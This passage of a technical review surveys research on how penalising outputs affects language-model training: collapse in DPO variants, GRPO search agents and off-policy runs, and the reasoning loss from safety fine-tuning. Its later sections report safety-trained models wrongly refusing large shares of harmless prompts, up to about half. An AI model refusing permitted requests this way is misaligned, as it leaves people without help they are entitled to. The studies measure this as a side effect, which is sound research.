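| Addition to the ranking loss | Share on one token | Degenerate samples |
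|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the chosen response | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Imitation, centring and a penalty on the offset | 20% | 6–12% |

With each of the first three, a rare token still took most of the released probability. In the last row, where a penalty limits how strongly the offset can raise any single token, the largest share went to an ordinary token. Combining this penalty with one on the offset's length worked on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with at most two points' loss in ranking accuracy where *ECHO* has a comparable run. Shrinking all the logits with a separate penalty still left about two thirds of the released probability on one token.

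The 71% figure understates how well the imitation term did, since only 2% of the samples were degenerate. The term can push the problem to positions after the end of the answer, which an ordinary test doesn't cover. On UltraFeedback, imitating the chosen response alone won 64% of comparisons with the base model, the full remedy won 65%, and centring without imitation won 20%. Controlling the offset prevented the collapse, but most of the improvement in the answers evidently came from imitating good ones.

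N-DPO's failure here is consistent with its success elsewhere, because its inventors added it to DPO and SimPO, whereas *ECHO* added it to a loss that pushes much harder. Even the full remedy has limits, since with six times the usual training on OLMo-2-7B, blocking one token shifted probability to punctuation, then to families of related words.

### Short answers and small models

The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Most of the *ECHO* runs trained adapters, although changing the adapter's size affected when collapse occurred but not whether it did. *ECHO* used three random seeds for each of its main settings and one for everything else.

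The texts were also short. Razin and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, and the reward models in *ECHO* scored samples of at most 256. A shift that affects every position equally would presumably persist in longer texts, but none of these studies tested reasoning over thousands of tokens or asked a model to use information from far back in its context. The reward-model comparisons also used one sample per prompt, so they can detect a model that writes gibberish but not one that writes fluently and gives a different answer each time.

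## Reinforcement learning runs: what penalising wrong answers does

The preference pairs in the experiments above mostly stayed fixed while the model changed. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so penalties fall mostly on text it was likely to produce, which in theory makes them milder. The strongest evidence that penalties help comes from a study that removed all rewards for right answers.

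### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones in reinforcement learning on mathematics. In each round the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only raised the probability of right solutions, while the other only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The researchers compared both with PPO and GRPO, using 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

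Their measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* sampled solutions to a problem are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the chance that *k* solutions drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 256 solutions are right, pass@1 is under 1% but pass@128 is about 75%. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

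| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone improved single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO and PPO did, without the loss at 256 attempts that came from rewarding right answers alone. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is one problem.) The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length, which Zhu and colleagues turned off for training. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH in one attempt, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Rewards alone didn't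 improve it, and made it worse on two of the three tests.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the softmax gradient. When training penalises a sampled token *y*, the logits move as derived earlier, with every change multiplied by $p_y$, which on average reflects how often the model samples that token. If the model is almost certain of a token, such as an ordinary grammatical word inside a wrong solution, the factor $1-p_y$ is close to zero and the penalty has little effect on it. The probability that a mistake loses goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model, and the penalties stop once the model stops making the mistake. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stayed close to the base model's under penalties alone but fell quickly under rewards alone.

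Judging by the scores, high entropy did not make the model less coherent. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@256 means that a model often fails at problems it can sometimes solve. On MATH the gap was 34 points for the base model, 21 after training on wrong answers and 17 after training on right ones. By this rough measure, penalties made the model more consistent across repeated attempts. Rewards alone narrowed the gap further, partly because the model stopped solving some problems altogether.

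The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the PPO and GRPO runs included a small KL penalty and the one-sided runs did not. Both models were also strong at mathematics for their size, so the probability taken from wrong answers could move to good alternatives. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when the researchers kept the rewards for right answers at a tenth of their usual weight. In the unlearning experiments, too, a model needed some training on good text while it unlearned bad text.

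Which wrong answers a developer penalises also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, partly because Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

### Right answers that lose probability

Penalising near misses also holds down the probability of right answers more than penalising other wrong answers does. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for likelihood displacement in GRPO. They had small models write eight solutions to each problem, kept the problems with a mix of right and wrong solutions, and made a single update on each, starting from the original weights every time. Some right solutions barely gained probability, and others lost it. When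 they set all negative advantages to zero and repeated the update, many of the right solutions that had gained least now gained several times as much.

In the worst cases, the wrong solutions were almost right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO's uniform penalty also hits the steps that such a solution shares with the right ones, and the size of the penalty makes this worse. If a share *p* of the solutions is right, Deng and colleagues show that GRPO weights each right and each wrong solution by

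$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When only one of eight solutions to a problem fails, that failure therefore gets seven times the weight of each failure on a problem with only one success. The heaviest penalties are for failures on problems that the model almost always solves, where a failed solution probably shares many steps with the successful ones.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 1.3% lower on average when trained only on right solutions, without penalties for wrong ones, than with ordinary GRPO. Weakening the penalty only on the tokens that most reduced the likelihood of right solutions improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Every update measured started from the same weights, so the measurements can't show whether displacement builds up over a run, though it does in search agents.

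### Search agents that lose their language

A search agent repeatedly queries a search engine and reads the returned documents until it is ready to answer a question. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three such agents with GRPO on questions that need facts from several documents. The reward was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. They called a run collapsed if its reward came within 2% of its peak and later stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row.

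All three agents collapsed: Qwen2.5-7B at step 58 of 205, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40 of 205 and Qwen2.5-3B at step 292 of 410. Their text first turned into a mixture of word fragments and stray symbols, then into endless repetition, often of pieces of the marker that opens the model's reasoning. Entropy rose in the first phase and fell in the second, so falling entropy did not mean the models were recovering. Wu and colleagues point out that the second phase resembles the squeezing effect.

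Garbled text appeared mostly in an agent's last round of searching, where the context is longest. That fits the worry about long contexts, but later rounds also have the fewest training examples, so length may not be the reason. The garbling doesn't fit the suppression hypothesis very well, because under that hypothesis penalised behaviour should come back, but these agents lost the ability to write sentences.

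Wu and colleagues blame two features of the penalties. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run, and many of them penalised good searches in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. The researchers counted a penalised search as probably correct if all the documents it returned had also appeared in successful attempts at the same question. By that standard, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. They read 100 steps that met the standard and judged 89 helpful.

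They then added three changes one at a time. Average F1 measures word overlap with the correct answers, and outputs with a perplexity above 50 count as nonsensical.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| Opening marker moved into the prompt | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Also weaker penalties on searches that found useful documents | 56.25 | 6.66% |
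| Also positive advantages on the final answer scaled up to match the negative ones | 56.70 | 0.00% |

Every attempt, right or wrong, begins its reasoning with the same marker, so GRPO kept raising and lowering that marker's probability. The smallest change was to put the marker in the prompt, so that training no longer adjusted its probability. With that change, the run lasted the full 205 steps. Rebalancing the advantages then removed the remaining nonsense.

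In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers left out the other two changes and varied only the weight on positive advantages. The agent did best when the positive and negative totals were equal. With a lower weight, its language decayed and training collapsed, while a higher weight kept it stable but limited how much it learned. This is good evidence that the ratio of penalty to reward matters in itself. The remedy left the penalties on final answers at full strength. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

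### A gradient explosion, step by step

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probabilities and gradients of search agents as their training collapses. In the run it describes in most detail, the reward rose at first while the probability of correct attempts hardly moved. Between steps 60 and 120 that probability declined slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradient norm stayed steady. After about step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the gradient norm shot up and the reward fell.

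This is literal gradient instability, and it came last. A developer watching the reward and the gradient norm would have seen nothing wrong for 120 steps, while one watching the probability of correct attempts would have seen the problem much earlier.

Deng and colleagues describe the decline as self-reinforcing. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful one, so penalising the failures lowered the probability of good opening searches. Less likely tokens have larger gradients, which makes the next penalty stronger. Search results add to the problem because the model didn't write them, and its next-word predictions become less certain after it reads them. This uncertainty grew with every round of searching.

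Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total probability of a step in an attempt that scored average or better. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models they tried, and none collapsed with the penalty. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of exactly correct answers was 48.0% with the penalty, compared with 35.0% at plain GRPO's best point before collapse. In one model, a penalty one twentieth as strong only delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220.

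The remedy counteracts any fall in a good step's probability, whatever the cause, so its success doesn't prove that penalties started the decline. Wu and colleagues found that it prevented collapse in two of their agents, but they couldn't get a usable model from Qwen2.5-3B with it.

PPO also penalises failures, yet Deng and colleagues note that it stays comparatively stable on the same kind of task. PPO's extra network estimates how well an attempt is going at each token, so a good first search need not receive the same penalty as a bad last one. This suggests that the instability comes more from penalising whole attempts at once than from penalising failures in general.

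### How penalties can outweigh rewards

In plain GRPO, advantages sum to zero within a group, so failures can't outweigh successes just by being more numerous. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven failures together get −2.65. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *R3L* that on hard tasks the failures in a group overwhelm the few successes.

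Rewards and penalties become unbalanced because GRPO sets an advantage for each attempt but applies it to every token in that attempt. Suppose a group has four right attempts of 100 tokens each, with advantages of +1, and four wrong attempts of 300 tokens each, with advantages of −1. If the loss averages over all the tokens in the group, as in both studies by Deng and colleagues, the rewards add up to 400 and the penalties to 1,200. Averaging within each attempt first would restore the balance.

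It can also break within one round of searching. If the model answers after two searches in its correct attempts but goes on to a third in its wrong ones, every token it writes in that third search gets a penalty. The total over the group may still be zero, but the model gets no reward from which to learn what a good third search looks like.

Even when the totals match, the gradients may differ, since they are roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.9 in right attempts and 0.5 in wrong ones, equal and opposite advantages produce gradients about five times as large for the penalised tokens. The clipping rule adds to this imbalance because it puts no upper limit on the weight of a penalised token.

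As a remedy, R3L multiplies positive advantages by three and trains only on the part of an attempt that follows the first diagnosed error. Combined with a method for retrying failed attempts, these changes improved results by 5% to 52% in relative terms. Training remained stable even though Shi and colleagues removed the KL penalty.

### Penalising the length of wrong answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on easy problems, so developers add a reward for brevity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested what happens when length also affects the reward of wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on groups of 16 answers. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the reward was

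$$r = c + \alpha\, c\, f(\ell) - \beta\,(1-c)\, f(\ell), \qquad f(\ell) = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the answer's length and *L* is the maximum length. With α fixed at 0.3, they varied β, the weight on the length of wrong answers.

| Run | Accuracy at the end | Average tokens | Collapse marked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | – |
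| β = 0, one random seed | 84.4% | 2,255 | No collapse |
| β = 0, another seed | 59.6% | 591 | Step 600 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | Step 600 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | Step 800 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | Step 1,000 |

Collapse here means answers too short to solve the problem, not gibberish. Lee and colleagues conclude that any penalty that varies continuously with the length of wrong answers, however small, leads to collapse, and that leaving it out doesn't guarantee stability. Runs whose length penalty switched on or off at a threshold stayed largely stable. The table supports their first conclusion only weakly. All three runs with β above zero collapsed, but that would happen one time in eight if every run had an even chance of collapsing. Runs with larger penalties also collapsed later, the reverse of what one would expect if the penalty were the cause.

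The formula may be part of the explanation. As printed, it penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, because *f* is larger for short answers. The researchers assume the opposite in their explanation. If they trained with the formula as printed, a larger β would have discouraged short answers, which would fit the later collapses.

They are right that normalisation creates a hazard, but they misdescribe it as advantages diverging when all the answers in a group are wrong and almost equal in length. The hazard is that a difference of one token can get as much weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose that a group has two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, and that the penalty is β per token. The standard deviation shrinks along with the difference in reward, so β cancels out and the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. Without a length term, the same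 group would have given no reward signal, which could explain why even a tiny penalty matters on problems that the model never solves.

Lee and colleagues propose rewarding brevity only in correct answers, and reducing that reward whenever accuracy drops. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this cut token use by 62% and left accuracy about the same as before training.

### Penalties on stale samples

Generating answers is slow, so developers often update the model several times on each batch. By the last update, the model is different from the one that wrote the answers. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested 1,024 updates per batch, where about four is normal. Under the usual clipping rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early because the rule discarded so many tokens. With a looser rule, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

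Before each collapse, the importance ratios of penalised tokens fell sharply, which means that the model had become much less likely to write them. Tian and colleagues called a penalised token a trigger if its ratio fell below a very small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. They then repeated the run, leaving out different parts of the penalised answers:

| Left out of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
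| Only the trigger tokens | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger except other triggers | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer, once it contains a trigger | Stable |

The harm came from the ordinary tokens after the trigger. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio and ignores how unlikely the text before it has become. The chance that the current model would reach position *t* at all, relative to the model that wrote the answer, is the product of all the earlier ratios:

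$$R_{t-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} \rho_j$$

Suppose the trigger has a ratio of 0.0001, the other earlier tokens have ratios of 1, and the next token has a ratio of 0.9. GRPO gives that token a weight of 0.9, but a weight that took the earlier text into account would be 0.00009. GRPO therefore keeps penalising the model, at nearly full strength, for tokens that follow text it would almost never write.

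This is the most precise ablation in these studies, because it removes only some penalties, keeps all the rewards and prevents the collapse. It also shows why fresh samples protect a model. Without numerical errors, every ratio on a fresh sample is 1, so no triggers can arise. However, the settings were far from normal practice, and the run with the usual clipping rule plateaued instead of collapsing. With the whole-answer rule as a safeguard, training on stale samples matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time.

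### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even fresh samples can be drawn from slightly different probabilities than those used to compute gradients, a problem called the training-inference mismatch. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two programs that add in different orders can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights.

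To test the effect of this mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced a slower program for generating answers, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The cleanest comparison used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so every sample came from the current version of the model. With the ordinary program, the larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, began to deteriorate after step 280. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on a separate competition. With the matching program, it kept improving, reaching 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the competition.

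The mismatch was small on average, but for a few tokens the two log-probabilities differed by about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. The runs differed only in whether the numerics matched. Both runs penalised answers with below-average scores, so in this setting penalties alone did not cause a collapse.

When trained with GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B kept a reward of about 0.93 with exact agreement. With the ordinary program, in the version that recalculates the old probabilities during training, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only after the reward had begun to fall, as it did with the search agents.

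The numerical mismatch and the penalties may not be entirely separate causes. The mismatch distorted the training signal more for tokens with a negative advantage than for tokens with a positive one, so it may have done some of its damage through the penalties. The study did not include a run of the mismatched program without penalties, which would have shown how much.

Developers without exact numerics can lower the learning rate instead. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and accuracy collapsed around step 300 as the mismatch grew. Reweighting samples to correct for the mismatch delayed the collapse, but only one of the corrections they tried prevented it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low and training stable, which suggests that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights and isn't just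 constant noise.

A low learning rate from the start makes learning slow, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign and found one in answer length, which rose around step 100 from an average of about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the gradient's error is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so the limit rises ninefold when answers triple. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals after this surge, down to a tenth of its original value, stabilised the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and improved their best scores. A lower learning rate shrinks the effect of rewards and penalties alike, so this remedy did not change the balance between them.

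### Too much training

A run can also go wrong while its reward keeps rising. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems. Its reward on the training set rose for over 700 steps, but its scores on AIME 2024 stopped improving or fell from about step 140. The model kept learning to solve new test problems while forgetting how to solve others. Up to 35% of the problems could be solved by an earlier checkpoint but not by a much later one.

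Their remedy, RLoop, collects right solutions from many points in a run, retrains the starting model to imitate them, and repeats the cycle. Averaged over four test sets, the model trained with RLoop solved 56% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 48% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on right answers alone reduced this kind of breadth. The results may differ because RLoop gathers solutions from many versions of the model, and these vary more than solutions from any one version.

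Repeating the same problems too often doesn't explain every collapse, though. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a quarter of the data, which meant about six passes through the problems by step 300 instead of one and a half. The model still collapsed, but slightly later than with the full set. With a fortieth of the data, or about 59 passes, it was still improving at step 300.

### Which cause matters most

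The ablations that cured a collapse, or avoided one, differ in what they did to the penalties.

| Setting | What the researchers changed | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent, 3B | Raised the rewards to match the penalties | Kept in full |
| Search agents, 3B and 7B | Protected the probability of good steps | Kept in full |
| Mathematics, 1,024 updates per batch | Dropped penalties after a trigger token | Partly removed |
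| Mathematics, fresh samples | Matched the numerics of the two programs | Kept in full |
| Mathematics, answers growing longer | Lowered the learning rate | Shrunk along with the rewards |

Penalties aren't enough on their own to cause a collapse, since most of the stabilised runs kept them in full. They do contribute in some settings, and the evidence is strongest for very stale samples and for search agents, where changing only the balance between reward and penalty determined whether training collapsed. In ordinary mathematics training on fresh samples, the controlled evidence points mainly to numerics. Staleness and numerics also seem to be separate problems, since the zero-mismatch study cites work by Marek and Ryabinin (2026) in which corrections that handle stale samples fail against numerical mismatch.

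The causes amplify each other, so their contributions can't be separated into percentages. A numerical error matters more in a long answer, and a penalty on a correct step does more damage once that step has become unlikely. The search-agent studies didn't use exactly matched numerics, so mismatch may have made their penalties more harmful.

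## Before-and-after tests of safety fine-tuning

Researchers give a model the same tests before and after training to see whether it has lost any ability. Most of these comparisons concern safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the best-known comparison, a model lost about half of its score on reasoning tests. But that training did not penalise any outputs, and later experiments suggest that much of the loss came from how the refusals were written.

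### The alignment tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before alignment minus its score afterwards. This includes losses from any cause, such as the model refusing to attempt problems it could still solve.

Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that modest interventions, such as a well-chosen prompt, did not make large models less capable. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered the scores of their model, InstructGPT, on several public language tests. They reduced the declines by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared ways of limiting the loss of abilities during RLHF. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between alignment and retained abilities.

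Since then, researchers have turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their ability depends partly on thinking at length, which fine-tuning might disrupt without removing any knowledge. Safety datasets for these models have also shrunk, from 40,000 examples in SafeChain, an early one, to about 1,000 in more recent ones.

### The Safety Tax experiment

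Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, began with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen chat model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, going through the set five times. They did this with two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal follows.
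- In their sample from SafeChain, a DeepSeek model reasons for several paragraphs about each request before it refuses.

They tested the models on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500. They also asked the models 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
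|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model far more willing to give harmful answers. Ten minutes of fine-tuning on short refusals, using eight GPUs, almost eliminated those answers. It also erased all of the model's reasoning gains and left it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

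Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time measuring reasoning only on GPQA.

| Training | DeepSeek-32B, GPQA | DeepSeek-32B, harmful | LIMO-32B, GPQA | LIMO-32B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.56 | 50.7 | 49.49 | 29.5 |
| Reasoned refusals | 54.55 | 42.1 | 41.41 | 30.5 |
| Short refusals | 40.40 | 6.3 | 34.85 | 1.2 |

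The paper concludes that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The results for LIMO-32B fit that description poorly, because the model got worse on both. After training on reasoned refusals, it scored eight points lower on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

### What else could explain the loss

This study's main limit as evidence about preference training is that all its safety training was SFT, which doesn't penalise any output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for the safety stage of R1. Their experiment shows that safety fine-tuning can harm a model's performance even without penalties, but it doesn't test what effect penalties would add.

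The short refusals all contained the same one-sentence thought, which the model saw 5,000 times over five passes. It may have learned to refuse harmful requests, to stop thinking after one sentence, or both. A model that stops thinking that early will do badly at competition mathematics even if it hasn't forgotten anything.

Chance may also explain some of the drop after training on reasoned refusals. AIME has 30 problems, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. The drop from 40% to 30% is only three problems, but it accounts for almost half of the fall in the model's average. DeepSeek-32B's drop on GPQA was two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. The collapse after training on short refusals is much too large to be chance.

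A control with equally short but harmless examples would show whether brevity or refusal lowered the average. It might use 1,000 ordinary questions, each with the thought "I can answer this directly" and a brief correct answer. If the average again fell to about 32%, the main cause would be short, repetitive reasoning. If it stayed near 63%, the cause would be the refusals. A second control, using harmless examples with long reasoning, would show how much five passes of any fine-tuning at the same learning rate lower the average.

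Huang and colleagues did not run this control, and the follow-up studies varied other things. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes fairly close. It built several safety datasets of 1,000 examples from one pool of prompts, with reasoning that was short, followed a template or had the default length. According to a later study by Xie and colleagues, shorter reasoning gave the better balance between safety and ability, which suggests that brevity is not the whole explanation. But these examples were all about safety, and the study also used harmless examples with much longer answers, which may have preserved the habit of long reasoning.

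### Refusals in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model, and guessed that this was because another DeepSeek model had written the data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, rewrite each thought and each refusal in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then trained s1.1-7B on either the original or the rewritten examples.

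They also used two datasets besides DirectRefusal. Each STAR-1 example has four to eight paragraphs of reasoning about safety policies. In R1-ACT, the reasoning is about whether the request is harmful. If it is, the reasoning ends with a fixed sentence and the answer is empty. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

| Training data | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
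|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave 38.3% safe answers. Training it on rewritten DirectRefusal refusals instead of the originals avoided about three quarters of the loss in reasoning score. The 32-billion-parameter version's reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original refusals and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones.

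In the example Xie and colleagues give, the rewritten thought is "For safety, I must not answer this question." It is as short as the original, so brevity alone can't explain the damage. R1-ACT did almost as much harm as DirectRefusal despite its longer reasoning, which also suggests that brevity isn't the only cause. Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to the distance between the safety data and the text the model would naturally write. But rewriting probably also added variety, because the examples no longer all contained the same sentence. Having a different model paraphrase the fixed sentence would help separate the effect of style from that of variety.

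They also varied the amount of data. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600. With the total fixed at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0% to 100%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. If so, a single run gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect, though both trends are about three times as large as that 12.6-point gap.

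Some of the lost score probably reflects refusals to do mathematics. A refusal is marked wrong, but it isn't evidence that the model can't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the model's answers to MATH-500 problems before and after training on DirectRefusal, which they attribute to the trained models repeating refusal phrases from their training data. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share that the model answered fell from 100% to about 50%. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, also read safety-trained models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems and found that some failed by skipping reasoning steps and others by refusing a harmless question.

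The scoring is another reason for doubt. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, solved 19.2% of MATH-500, whereas Cai and colleagues measured 67.4% on 500 MATH problems. The lower figure may be partly due to answers that the scoring software could not recognise, and the same fault could exaggerate the effect of any training that changes how a model formats its answers.

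Gentler training eliminated the loss in reasoning performance in one case. Xie and colleagues trained only adapters on the rewritten refusals, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. Safe answers rose to 98.7%, and the average reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. The original refusals had no effect on safety in this setup. Full fine-tuning on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, though the model again refused about half of the harmless prompts.

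### Safety training that penalises answers

Reinforcement learning for safety does lower the probability of bad answers. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of it with supervised training on three DeepSeek reasoning models. The PPO and GRPO baselines used a single reward for whether the response was safe, so under GRPO an unsafe answer got a negative advantage when its group also contained safe ones. The ability scores below are averages over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and a test of general knowledge.

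| Training | Ability, 1.5B | Ability, 7B | Ability, 14B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 | 44.03 |
| Imitating STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 | 82.77 |
| PPO | 44.09 | 62.10 | 72.21 | 83.50 |
| GRPO | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 | 78.65 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 | 92.80 |

At every size, PPO and GRPO reduced the model's ability less than imitating STAR-1 did. The difference is tiny for the 7B model under GRPO, and the methods used different training data, so the table doesn't prove that penalties reduce ability less than imitation does. The results still make it hard to argue that penalties are the main cause of the loss.

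SAVeR² starts with brief imitation training on 100 examples, then runs GRPO on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. It rewards four properties of a response to a harmful prompt: the reasoning identifies the danger, nothing in the response is harmful, the reasoning and the answer agree, and the answer offers something useful. GPT-4o assigns the safety scores, although the paper's title describes the rewards as verifiable. Answers to the reasoning problems can be checked more directly, for example by running a program. SAVeR² also chooses prompts of medium difficulty for each model, because training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

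The 7B model lost 0.68 points of ability on average, and the other two gained slightly. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which kept almost all of its measured knowledge after hundreds of steps of penalised safety training. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, while its share of safe responses on a separate benchmark rose from 94.63% to 98.80%.

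The side effect was clearer in refusals. Before training, the 7B model wrongly refused 4.67% of harmless prompts across three tests. After SAVeR² training without harmless prompts, it refused 47.67%. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.33%. Mathematics and programming tests can miss this change almost completely.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares imitation and penalties more closely, because it applies SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO to the same safety dataset of 10,000 examples. The figures below are unweighted averages of its reported scores on six tests of ability and four of safety.

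| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, ability | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, ability | Llama-3.1-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 62.7 |
| SFT | 53.7 | 85.4 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 55.3 | 72.6 | 40.4 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.8 | 88.4 | 43.1 | 79.7 |

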